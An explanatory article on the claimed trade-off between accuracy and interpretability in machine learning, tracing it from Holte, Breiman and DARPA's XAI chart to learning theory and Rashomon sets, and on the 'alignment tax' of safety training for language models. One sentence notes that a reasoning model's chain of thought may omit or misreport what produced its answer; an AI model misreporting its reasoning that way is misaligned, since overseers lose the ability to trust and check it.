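# The accuracy–interpretability trade-off and the alignment tax

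## What do the two claims say?

The accuracy–interpretability trade-off is the claim that a machine-learning model predicts less well if its makers require it to have a form that people can follow. The alignment tax is the performance lost, or the extra computing power or development time needed, when an AI system is built to act as people intend, compared with one built without that aim. The associated claim is that this tax exists. The trade-off mostly concerns models that forecast an outcome from records, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Discussion of the alignment tax now mostly concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. Both claims have drawn much argument because anyone who accepts either one has a reason to leave out a safeguard.

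### Predictions and their scores

In supervised prediction, an analyst gives a learning algorithm many past cases with known outcomes. A bank might supply records of 20,000 old loans, each listing the borrower's income, debts and payment history, and whether the borrower defaulted. The algorithm searches for a rule that links those entries to the outcome, and the bank applies the rule to new applicants. Such data are called tabular because they are arranged in rows and columns, here with one row per loan. Each column has a meaning before any learning begins, whereas a single pixel in a photograph means little on its own.

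To judge the rule, analysts hold back some of the old cases and compare the predictions with what happened. Accuracy is the share of cases that the model gets right, and it can be high even for a useless model. If 10% of borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is 90% accurate. Analysts therefore often also report the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A model that orders every such pair correctly has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The useless model also gets 0.5, because it gives everybody the same risk and a tie counts as half.

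### One loan, decided twice

Suppose that an applicant made one late payment last year, spends 45% of her income on debt repayments, has held her job for five years and has no savings. The bank scores her with four lines, invented here for illustration:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Late payment in the past two years | 2 |
| Debt repayments above 40% of income | 2 |
| Less than a year in the current job | 1 |
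| Savings worth three months' income | −1 |

The bank refuses anyone with 3 points or more. She has 4, so it refuses her. She can check the sum by hand, and she can see that bringing her repayments under 40% of her income would lower her score to 2 points and get her the loan. The score is an interpretable model because its own form lets a person follow how it reaches a prediction. An algorithm can produce such a score from data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a five-line example that predicts the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of release. The predicted risk is 50.0% for a total of 1 point and 95.3% for 4 points.

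The bank could instead decide the same application with 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. The software runs the applicant's record through all 500 trees, adds up the numbers, and converts the total into a risk of default, say 31%. The bank refuses anyone above 20%. A person could read any single tree, but nobody can hold all 500 in mind and see how debts and job history combine, so the whole is a black-box model.

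A model can also be a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. Publishing a formula does not change its accuracy, so the trade-off claim is about models that are too complex to understand.

The bank can run a separate method after the decision to give the refused applicant a post hoc explanation. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, describe two common methods: LIME approximates the black box with a simple linear formula, and SHAP divides a prediction into shares, one for each input. The bank might then tell her that her debts were the main reason, or that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Rudin objects that such an explanation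 cannot match the black box in every case, because a perfect copy would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

Fields differ in how simple a model must be to count as interpretable, and Rudin thinks no general definition is possible. She writes that interpretability is usually a constraint on the model's form. For example, the analyst may allow only a few terms or require that the predicted risk never fall as debt rises.

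### From base model to assistant

Explaining the alignment tax requires some different terms. A language model begins as a base model, which developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A base model is a poor assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, points out that it may well follow one quiz question with another, because quiz questions tend to come in lists.

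Post-training is everything that developers do afterwards to turn this predictor into an assistant. They usually start by training the model to imitate demonstrations of good responses to instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes it in three steps. First, people rank several responses to the same prompt. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, further training pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model rates highly. Post-training also includes safety training, which uses many of the same methods to teach a model, for example, to refuse to help with malware.

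Reasoning models, a newer type, also write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Writing these steps improves results in mathematics and coding but takes more computation for each answer. An overseer can read the chain of thought, though it may leave out or misreport what produced the answer.

With a model before safety training and a model after it, researchers can put a number on the tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses a subtraction:

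tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

Both scores come from the same set of general tests. A fall from 62 to 60 is a tax of 2 points. A rise in the score is a negative tax, or alignment bonus.

The subtraction is narrower than the usual meaning of "alignment tax". The Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a discussion site for alignment researchers, also counts developers' time and extra computing power. It uses a different baseline too, comparing the aligned system with an unaligned alternative. A rival developer's unaligned system may well have had its own post-training, aimed purely at skill. The entry defines two extremes: "No Tax", where alignment does not reduce performance and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, and "Max Tax", where alignment destroys all performance. It describes the likely outcome as between the two.

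### Necessity, practice and resources

People who argue about either claim can mean at least three things by it, and evidence for one may leave the others untouched.

On the necessity reading, the best system that meets the requirement must be worse than the best system that doesn't have to meet it, however skilled and patient the builders are. Rudin attacks this reading, and specifically the word "necessarily", when she calls the trade-off a myth. She allows that some high-stakes application may need a complete black box, but says she has not met one in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance.

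*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes inevitability in its definition of the alignment tax, which states that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. But the studies it describes show only that particular training methods lowered scores and that attempts to repair the damage left a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, reviews similar evidence and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that some loss is unavoidable.

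The more modest practice reading is that the interpretable or aligned systems teams build perform worse than the others. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) state the trade-off in roughly this form in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They write that accuracy and explainability "generally tend to trend in opposite directions", although simple models perform competitively on simpler problems. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes the matching worry that aligned language models may be weaker than raw ones. Researchers can check this directly by testing a model with and without the alignment step.

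However, what teams build depends on what they try. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never attempt an interpretable model, and Rudin attributes much of this neglect among researchers to belief in the trade-off. If she is right, the belief helps produce the record that seems to confirm it. She also criticises a chart of the trade-off from DARPA, the US defence research agency, asking whether anyone would think it fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep-learning model from 2018.

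On the resources reading, the safer system can perform just as well but takes more time, labour or computing power to develop. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more effort, because constrained problems are generally harder to solve than unconstrained ones and someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable. She thinks the effort is worthwhile when a flawed model could do serious harm.

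*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates an AI system's performance from the resources it requires by asking whether the system is as good as its rivals, as cheap, and available as early. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* makes a similar division and gives a rough guess that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it started from. The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, but a fairly good model later took three, with code and data to reuse, so the resources needed can shrink with experience. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds the difficulty of fitting a safety technique into existing training, and predicts that developers will prefer techniques that are easy to adopt and do little damage to capability.

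Lost performance can sometimes be measured as the extra resources needed to make up for it. If an aligned model matches the unaligned one only when it produces two answers and keeps the better, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* counts this as a 100% tax, since every task takes twice the computation. This measure works only when extra computation can close the gap.

The resources reading can be true while the necessity reading is false. Suppose that no model can exceed an AUC of 0.78 on the bank's loans, because the records contain no more information about who will default. An analyst trains the 500 trees with standard software and reaches 0.78 in two working days. Her first points score also takes two days and reaches 0.74. She then spends another 28 days with a loan officer, redefining the columns and searching for better point values, and ends with a four-line score that also reaches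 0.78. The necessity reading is false because the best interpretable model is as accurate as the best black box. The resources reading is true because the score took 30 days and the trees took two. If the bank had stopped after the first two days of work on the score, it would have found the practice reading true as well, and might have wrongly concluded that an interpretable model must have an AUC 0.04 lower.

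### The Pareto frontier

Readability and safety come in degrees, so comparing one constrained system with one unconstrained system shows only part of the trade-off. Suppose the bank wants a model that is short as well as accurate, and the best possible scores reach an AUC of 0.72 with two lines, 0.76 with three and 0.78 with four. These scores form the Pareto frontier, the set of options where improving one goal means worsening another. Adding a fourth line raises the AUC by 0.02 but makes the score longer. The 500 trees are not on the frontier, because the four-line score is just as accurate and far shorter.

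Now suppose the bank has been using a nine-line score, drawn up by hand, with an AUC of 0.73. This score lies inside the frontier, so the bank can replace it with the three-line score and get a model that is both shorter and more accurate. The old score fell short because it was poorly constructed, not because of a conflict between the two goals.

Rudin reports something similar from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Because the team could interpret its results, it found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting them improved performance significantly. The most accurate models the team found were sparse, with few terms.

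Improving on both measures at once does not rule out a trade-off. The bank that drops its nine-line score still has to choose between three lines and four. Similarly, a language model that becomes both safer and more capable after training must have started inside the frontier. It remains an open question whether the best possible aligned model gives up some capability.

Researchers can only draw a frontier through systems they have. In *Value Alignment Tax* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen language model to put less weight on power as a value, using one method based on demonstrations and another based on preferences. They saved six versions during training for each method, plotted the intended change against a measure of side effects across the model's values, and connected the versions that no other version of the same method beat on both counts. The two methods produced different frontiers.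 Each frontier shows the best that one method achieved on one model, so a better method could go beyond both.

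## Where did the belief that transparent models predict worse come from?

The belief has no single origin, but it took its present form between the early 1990s and the late 2010s. One of the earliest papers to test it, Holte's *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (1993), found evidence against it. Holte listed "accuracy-complexity tradeoff" among his keywords, so the idea was already familiar. He remarked that people do not intuitively expect very simple rules to solve real problems, and he measured how much accuracy such rules lose.

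### Rules with one column

Holte wrote a program called 1R, which produces a rule based on a single column of the data. The program first divides columns of numbers into intervals. For each column, it then makes a rule that predicts the most common outcome for each value, and it keeps the rule with the fewest errors on the training cases. For the bank's loans, that rule might be "refuse anyone with a late payment in the past two years".

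Holte compared 1R with C4, a leading program for building decision trees, on 16 datasets that machine-learning researchers often used. He trained both programs on a random two-thirds of each dataset, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results of 25 such splits.

The one-column rules (1R) were 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4's trees on average, but two datasets accounted for much of the gap. On chess endgames, 1R scored 67.6% and C4 scored 99.2%. On soybean diseases, 1R scored 81.0% and C4 scored 97.5%. The average gap on the other 14 datasets was 3.1 points. C4's trees were also less complicated in use than they looked, since a typical case needed only 2.3 questions, while the longest branches had 6.6 on average.

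Some of these gaps were small because neither program had learned much. In the breast cancer data, predicting the more common outcome for every patient is right 70.3% of the time. C4 reached 72.0%, and 1R fell below that baseline at 68.7%. Holte also acknowledged that his datasets left out "hard" problems, such as predicting the structure of a protein from its amino acids.

A small decision tree is an interpretable model, so Holte's experiment mostly compared very simple models with somewhat less simple ones. It could not show how either would perform against a black box. Holte concluded that anyone who uses a complex rule should show that it is accurate enough to justify the extra complexity.

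### Breiman's trees and forests

The best-known statement of the trade-off came eight years later from Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had helped develop decision trees. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. Members of the first assume that a particular kind of formula produced the data, estimate its coefficients, and draw conclusions from them. Members of the second treat the process behind the data as unknown and judge a model by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and thought they often trusted formulas that fitted the data badly.

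Breiman's main aim was to persuade statisticians to take prediction seriously. While arguing for this, he wrote that in prediction "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict", and he used decision trees as his main example. In the late 1970s he had grown a large tree to study delays in criminal cases and explained it to Colorado judges. One branch separated District N, where cases took longer, from the other districts. As Breiman left, he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

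Random forests gave the opposite result. Breiman graded them A+ for prediction but F for interpretability, since they are black boxes. To build a forest, the software grows 50 or 100 trees, each on a slightly altered version of the data, and lets each question in a tree use only a few randomly chosen columns. The trees therefore make different mistakes, many of which cancel out when the trees vote on a new case and the majority decides.

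He tested single trees and forests on ten datasets, and the forests made fewer errors on all of them. These are six of the results:

| Dataset | Error of a single tree | Error of a forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Soybean | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

The size of the advantage depends heavily on the problem. It is about one percentage point on the diabetes data and almost eleven on the handwritten digits. But each column in the digits data records the brightness of one pixel, so a reader would learn little from a tree that splits on those columns anyway.

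Holte had used the same 214 glass samples. His one-column rules had an error rate of 46.2%, compared with 36.8% for C4's decision trees and 22.0% for Breiman's random forest. Breiman trained on a larger share of the data, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that C4 was far from the best achievable result. Simple rules that came close to the decision trees of 1993 could therefore still predict much less accurately than the random forests of 2001.

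Breiman's experiment shows only that a forest beats a single tree grown by one standard method, and a single tree is just one kind of interpretable model. Another of his examples, which used records of 155 hepatitis patients, shows how much the choice of model can matter. Of those patients, 32 died, so predicting that everyone survives gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, had an error of 17.4% when it used all 19 inputs. A random forest had an error of 12.3%.

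Breiman then scrambled the values in one column at a time and measured how much the forest's errors increased. Two columns stood out, and they carried nearly the same information. When he ran logistic regression on just one of them, its error fell to 15.7%, which was lower than with all 19 columns and closed a third of the gap to the forest.

Breiman needed the forest to find that column, which fits his advice to build the most accurate model first and then try to understand it. He also thought it was a mistake to frame the matter as a choice between accuracy and interpretability, because a model's purpose is to provide reliable information and a complex model can do that too. People who cite him only for the conflict between the two leave out this part of his argument. The same article gave the name "Rashomon" to the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well.

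### What the discussants replied

The journal printed four comments alongside the article. Emanuel Parzen largely welcomed it, although he thought statistics had many cultures, not two. The other three raised objections relevant to the trade-off.

David Cox objected to making prediction the main test of a model. He accepted that a black box might be best for forecasting floods over the next few hours, where new cases resemble the old ones. But people often want to know what would happen under different conditions, such as how many cancers would be avoided if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Cox thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed about these cases but thought Cox relied on formulas far too widely.

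Bradley Efron doubted the comparisons themselves. He wrote that new methods always look better than old ones, because researchers can easily choose favourable examples or put less effort into tuning "the dull old standard". Breiman answered that he had once been just as sceptical about neural networks, until he saw them solve one difficult prediction problem after another. He added that science generally moves from simple models to complex ones, as physics did from Newton to general relativity.

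Bruce Hoadley offered a direct counterexample. He worked for Fair, Isaac, a company that had sold credit scores since the 1960s. Its scorecards were what statisticians now call generalized additive models, which calculate a separate contribution from each input and add them up. Lenders insisted on understanding the scores, and lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve them, so the company imposed constraints. For example, a worse record of late payment could never improve a score.

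Hoadley had built a large scorecard with 27 characteristics and 162 weights. It slightly outperformed, on the test cases, a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built on the same data. Hoadley had expected to improve the scorecard by adding interactions between inputs, but nothing he tried helped. He suggested that some characteristics already stood in for the missing interactions, since analysts had constructed them carefully from the raw records. One was the number of times in six months that a customer had been more than two months behind on payments.

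Hoadley proposed, half in jest, a "Ping-Pong theorem". If his company showed Breiman its best result, Breiman could beat it with a random forest, and the company could then beat the forest with a better scorecard. Hoadley published no error rates for his example, admitted that it might not hold for every dataset, and worked for a firm that sold scorecards. Even so, the most famous statement of the trade-off appeared in print together with his case against it.

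### The pneumonia patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Researchers from several institutions trained models for the task. The best neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, so choosing the more transparent model seemed to mean giving up accuracy.

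The researchers had also trained a model made of readable rules on the same data. One of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

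As a hypothetical example, suppose that 11 in 100 pneumonia patients without asthma die. Among those with asthma, 20 in 100 would die with ordinary care, but intensive care lowers that to 5 in 100. The records show only the lower rate, so a model trained on them predicts that patients with asthma are less likely to die. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, it would take away the intensive care that had kept these patients' death rate low.

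The researchers could find the rule in the readable model and delete it. The neural network had learned from the same records and had probably picked up the same pattern, but they could not inspect it for that pattern or others like it. They decided that the network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, apparently giving up 0.09 of AUC for safety.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a newer kind of generalized additive model. In simplified form, it calculates

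risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₁₂(age, asthma) + …

and converts the score into a probability of death. Each f is a curve or a small table that the algorithm learns from the data, and a doctor can look at each one as a chart. The model also allows a limited number of terms that combine two inputs, which the last term illustrates, and a doctor can view these as heat maps.

The data covered about 14,000 patients. The additive model had an AUC of 0.858 with the paired terms and 0.854 without them, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, 0.849 for boosted trees (another method that combines many trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The readable model therefore did slightly better than both tree-based black boxes and about as well as the neural network of the 1990s. Logistic regression's AUC had risen from 0.77 to 0.84 between the two reports, so part of the original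 gap may have come from how the researchers had prepared the data or the models.

The new model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, because the records had not changed. This time the doctors could see the term on a chart and remove or redraw it. Doing so could slightly lower the AUC on the old records, since the test patients with asthma had received intensive care too, but the corrected model would still be safer for deciding whom to admit. A model can therefore score higher on past cases by relying on a pattern that would harm future patients.

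### DARPA's chart

The trade-off reached a much wider audience through DARPA. In August 2016 the agency invited proposals for a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence, or XAI. In the funding announcement, it described "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It cited no experiment for its claim that the best-performing methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, while the most explainable, such as decision trees, are less accurate.

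The agency did give a historical reason. Early AI systems reasoned with logical rules and could print out their steps, but they were expensive to build and failed in messy real situations. Later systems learned internal representations from data, which made them more effective and harder to explain. This is a fair summary of how the field developed, but it does not show that a readable model of the same data would have done worse, because the early and later systems differed in much more than readability. For instance, engineers wrote the old rules by hand, while the newer systems learned from examples.

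David Gunning, who managed the programme, presented the idea in his slides for prospective applicants as a chart of prediction accuracy against explainability. It placed deep learning high in accuracy and low in explainability, decision trees the reverse, and other methods in between. The axes had no numbers, and the positions did not come from any named dataset. The slides labelled explainability "notional". The chart illustrated an opinion about how the methods compared, and Rudin criticises it partly for its lack of data.

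DARPA used the chart to argue for research that would improve on the trade-off it showed. The agency wanted methods that were easier to explain and still performed well, and it suggested three approaches. Researchers could change deep learning so that networks learned features people can understand, develop better interpretable models, or treat any existing model as a black box and work out a simpler approximation from its behaviour as a post hoc explanation. In a programme update from November 2017, Gunning drew the aim as two curves, marked "Today" and "Tomorrow".

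The programme therefore rested on the practice reading of the trade-off. Funding research to improve the trade-off would have had little point if the strongest form of the necessity reading were true. But the word "inherent" suggests necessity, and DARPA planned for some loss in performance. Its announcement recommended work on interpretable models "even if their performance is less than optimal".

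Work began in May 2017 with 11 teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. The 2017 update listed six of the 11 under its heading for explaining deep networks. DARPA also planned to collect some of the measurements that the chart lacked. Evaluators would record how well each system performed its task and how much its explanations helped users, and compare the system with a leading one that offered no explanations.

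### How the claim spread

The wording changed a little as people repeated it. In their 2019 overview, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha reprinted the chart and called it "notional" in the text. They softened the general claim to there "seems to be" an inherent tension. But they described decision trees as among "the least accurate" methods, where the 2016 announcement had called them "less accurate". Holte's and Breiman's results do not support such a broad ranking, since 1R usually did worse than a tree and a forest's lead over a tree could be as small as one percentage point.

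Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2020) drew a similar chart in a widely read survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges*. On it they marked an area where they hoped new methods would improve on the existing trade-off. In the same discussion, they agreed with Rudin that a more complex model is not necessarily more accurate, which conflicted with their chart. Mumuni and Mumuni still described much the same trade-off in 2025.

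## When must restricting a learner to interpretable models cost accuracy?

DARPA called the tension between accuracy and explainability inherent, but gave no argument for this. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, reprinted DARPA's chart and modeled the trade-off mathematically. In their analysis, restricting an analyst with unlimited data and computing power to interpretable models reduces accuracy only if no interpretable model matches the best model available. An analyst with limited data may do better under the restriction even when no interpretable model is as accurate as the best one, because choosing from fewer models makes the analyst less likely to be misled by chance patterns.

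### Restricting the choice of models

Dziugaite and colleagues study what happens when someone insists on interpretable models, without defining interpretability themselves. Suppose an analyst considers a large class of models, H, and someone judges whether each one is interpretable. The interpretable models form a smaller class, H_I. For example, if H contains decision trees of every size, H_I might contain only those with at most four questions. The judgement can depend on how a model is written as well as on what it predicts, so H may contain a readable and an unreadable version of the same rule.

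The learner picks the model that makes the fewest errors on the training cases. It searches all of H if the analyst imposes no requirement, and only H_I if the analyst insists on interpretability. The analyst cares about the risk of the chosen model, which is the probability that it misclassifies a new case. This risk has two parts:

risk = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the risk of the best model in the class, the one an analyst would pick with perfect knowledge of future cases. Estimation error is the added risk of choosing a model from limited data.

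Restricting the search cannot lower the approximation error, because every model in H_I is also in H. The error stays the same if some interpretable model is as good as the best in H, and otherwise it rises. This is true of any restriction, even a pointless one such as allowing only trees with an even number of questions.

Estimation error often falls when the class shrinks, because the best record among fewer rules usually owes less to luck. If rules predict default by tossing a coin, each should be right on about 50 of 100 past loans. The luckiest of 10 such rules will typically be right on about 58, and the luckiest of 1,000 will probably be right on at least 65. A learner that picks the rule with the best record will pick a lucky one, which will be right only about half the time on new loans.

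Real models are not independent coin tosses, so counting them is a poor measure of this danger. Learning theorists often use the VC dimension instead, which is the largest number of cases that the models in a class can label in every possible way. Take the rules of the form "refuse anyone whose debt repayments exceed t% of income". By moving t, the analyst can accept or refuse any single applicant. But no value of t refuses the less indebted of two applicants and accepts the other, so the VC dimension is 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimation error from n training cases is at most a constant times

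√((VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / n)

H_I cannot have a larger VC dimension than H, so its guarantee is at least as good. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and a learner searching H may do much better than that. Restricting the learner to H_I may therefore reduce estimation error a lot, a little or not at all.

Restricting a learner to interpretable models lowers accuracy if it raises approximation error by more than it lowers estimation error. Otherwise, accuracy stays the same or improves. Dziugaite and colleagues use this to explain why some researchers report a trade-off and others report none.

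### How the amount of data changes the answer

As an invented example, suppose the best model in H misclassifies 8% of a bank's loans and the best model in H_I misclassifies 10%. With 500 training cases, estimation error adds 6 percentage points for H and 2 for H_I. Suppose also that estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so four times as much data halves it.

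| Training cases | Error when searching H | Error when searching H_I |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8% + 6% = 14% | 10% + 2% = 12% |
| 2,000 | 8% + 3% = 11% | 10% + 1% = 11% |
| 50,000 | 8% + 0.6% = 8.6% | 10% + 0.2% = 10.2% |

The interpretable model is more accurate when trained on 500 loans and less accurate when trained on 50,000. As the bank collects more data, the gap approaches 2 points, the difference in approximation error between the two models. More data cannot remove this difference, so it is what matters for the necessity reading of the trade-off.

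If the best interpretable model also had an error of 8%, it would beat the unrestricted model by 4 percentage points with 500 cases and by 0.4 points with 50,000. Its lead would keep shrinking as cases were added, but restricting the learner to interpretable models would never reduce accuracy.

Restricting the model may have improved accuracy on Breiman's hepatitis data, where his logistic regression made fewer errors with one column than with all 19. Every one-column model is a 19-column model with the other 18 weights set to zero, so dropping the columns cannot have lowered the approximation error. If the improvement was real, it came from lower estimation error, which is plausible with only 155 patients.

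The square-root rule does not always apply. When H contains a nearly perfect model, H's estimation error can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of cases, so four times as much data cuts it to a quarter. Suppose the approximation errors were 0% for H and 2% for H_I, and the estimation errors at 500 cases were the same as before. Under the square-root rule, the two classes would again tie at 2,000 cases. If H's estimation error shrank at the faster rate and H_I's did not, they would tie at about 850. An interpretable model's advantage on small datasets can therefore disappear with less data when nearly perfect prediction is possible.

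The model also assumes that the learner only minimises errors on the training cases. A random forest also averages its trees, which lowers estimation error without shortening the forest. An analyst with 500 loans cannot assume that the full 6 points would apply to a forest, so small datasets favour interpretable models less reliably than the table suggests.

### A readable formula that is hard to find

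So far we have assumed that the learner can find the model with the fewest training errors. In practice this search can take too long, and Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which requiring the model to have a readable form makes the search too slow.

Suppose every column in the bank's records holds a yes or a no, and the analyst wants a rule with three terms, such as:

predict default if (late payment AND high debt) OR (new job AND no savings) OR (late payment AND no savings)

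The rule may have only three terms, but each term may contain any number of conditions. Suppose some rule of this form fits the records perfectly. Computer scientists have proved that, unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a low-error rule of this form. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of columns. Roughly, RP = NP would mean that computers could use random choices to quickly solve every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe this is false.

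The analyst can avoid the difficulty by accepting a longer form, in which the rule becomes a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause joins one condition from each of the three terms with OR, as in "late payment OR new job OR no savings". A borrower satisfies at least one of the terms exactly when the borrower satisfies every possible clause of this kind. The rule above has two conditions in each term, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 clauses. With four conditions in each term there would be 64.

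A learner can find a list of clauses quickly. Twenty columns give 40 possible conditions, a yes and a no for each column, and 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 ways to pick three of them. The learner starts with all 64,000 clauses and deletes each one that is false for any borrower who defaulted. If some three-term rule fits the records perfectly, none of its clauses are deleted, and the remaining list fits perfectly too. But the list may contain thousands of clauses, and there may be no way to turn it back into three terms.

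A perfect readable rule exists in this example, so the approximation error is zero with or without the three-term requirement. The requirement increases computing time but does not lower the accuracy attainable in principle. In this mathematical case, the resources reading is therefore true and the necessity reading is false.

A shortage of computing time can still reduce accuracy. If the analyst has to stop searching early, she may end up with a three-term rule that makes more errors than the long list. Dziugaite and colleagues call this optimisation error. A comparison of the two models would then show a gap in accuracy, even though a better readable rule exists.

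The three-term rule is harder to compute than the long form, but it needs less data. The number of training cases needed to guarantee a low error grows in proportion to the number of columns for the three-term rule, and with the cube of that number for the long form.

The proof concerns the hardest cases as the number of columns grows, so it does not show that a bank with 20 columns of data would fail to find a good short rule. It also assumes that a perfect rule exists, which is unlikely for loans.

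### Many models that are almost as good

An analyst usually cannot tell in advance whether H_I contains a model as good as the best in H. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, later retitled *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, proposed a clue based on the effect that Breiman named "Rashomon". The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose training error is within a chosen margin, θ, of the lowest:

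training error of the model ≤ lowest training error in the class + θ

The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of models in the class that belong to this set. If 1,000 of 100,000 models are within the margin, the ratio is 1%.

A large Rashomon set makes it more likely that at least one good model is also simple. In the easiest version of the argument, the simple models are a random sample of the larger class. If the ratio is r and there are k simple models, the chance that at least one is in the Rashomon set is about

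1 − (1 − r)^k

With a ratio of 1%, 100 simple models give a 63% chance and 500 give a 99% chance. Semenova and colleagues also account for the uncertainty from limited training data. For a class of 100,000 models and a ratio of 1%, they calculate that 526 randomly chosen models are enough for the lowest training error among them to be close, with 99% probability, to the lowest risk in the whole class. If the ratio is 0.1%, the analyst needs 5,156 models.

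Nobody chooses simple models at random, and Semenova and colleagues call this version artificial. Their more realistic version assumes that every good complex model has a simple model that makes similar predictions, and that models with similar predictions have similar errors. If both assumptions hold, a larger Rashomon set can contain more simple models.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that every good complex model has a simple neighbour with a similar error. If that holds, the best complex model has such a neighbour too, so a simple model that is almost as accurate must exist, however small the Rashomon set is. A larger set means that there are more such models and that they are easier to find. In the terms used by Dziugaite and colleagues, the assumption is that restricting the learner to simple models raises approximation error only slightly.

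How plausible this is depends partly on the number of inputs. Semenova and colleagues cite a result about models that divide the possible inputs into N blocks and make a single prediction for each, as a decision tree does. For a smoothly varying target, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs. Halving that error takes twice as many blocks with one input but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many with ten, and a model with that many blocks is hardly simple. Real problems may need far fewer, since the guarantee has to cover difficult targets as well as easy ones.

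They also measured Rashomon ratios on 38 classification datasets from the public UCI repository. They could not count every possible model, so they sampled 250,000 seven-level decision trees for each training split. They used these samples to estimate the share of trees whose error was within 5 percentage points of the lowest error achieved by any of five standard algorithms, including logistic regression, single decision trees and random forests.

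On the datasets with the largest ratios, the five algorithms had training accuracies within about 5 points of one another and predicted new cases about as well. The algorithms did not differ greatly on any dataset with a large ratio. Semenova and colleagues therefore suggest running several very different algorithms as a simple test. If they perform alike, the analyst has some reason to think that the Rashomon set is large and that a search for an interpretable model will succeed. The test is not conclusive, since the algorithms also performed alike on some datasets with small ratios. If the algorithms perform differently, the theory gives no such reason to expect success, and the analyst may need a more complex model.

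The "large" ratios in this experiment were only about 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ per cent. At 10⁻³⁷ per cent, an analyst would need more than 10³⁹ randomly chosen models to be 99% sure of including a good one. The random-sample argument therefore cannot explain why simple algorithms did well on these datasets. They did well because they search for models that fit the data.

The margin of 5 points is also wide. In the invented loan example, the best interpretable model was 2 points worse than the best model overall, so it would count as almost equally good, but a bank that makes thousands of loans might find that loss too large. If an interpretable model is in the Rashomon set, any loss in training accuracy is no larger than the margin, but the analyst still has to decide whether the margin is acceptable.

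### Why noisy outcomes help simple models

Rashomon ratios are often large for data about lending, health care and criminal justice. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that randomness in the outcomes helps explain why. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on events that nobody can predict from the application, such as illness or job loss. They cite work estimating that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong or noisy.

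Suppose that noise randomly reverses 20% of all outcomes in the invented loan example. The error of the best model in H rises from 8% to 0.08 × 80% + 0.92 × 20% = 24.8%, and the error of the best model in H_I rises from 10% to 26%. The noise therefore shrinks the gap between them from 2 percentage points to 1.2.

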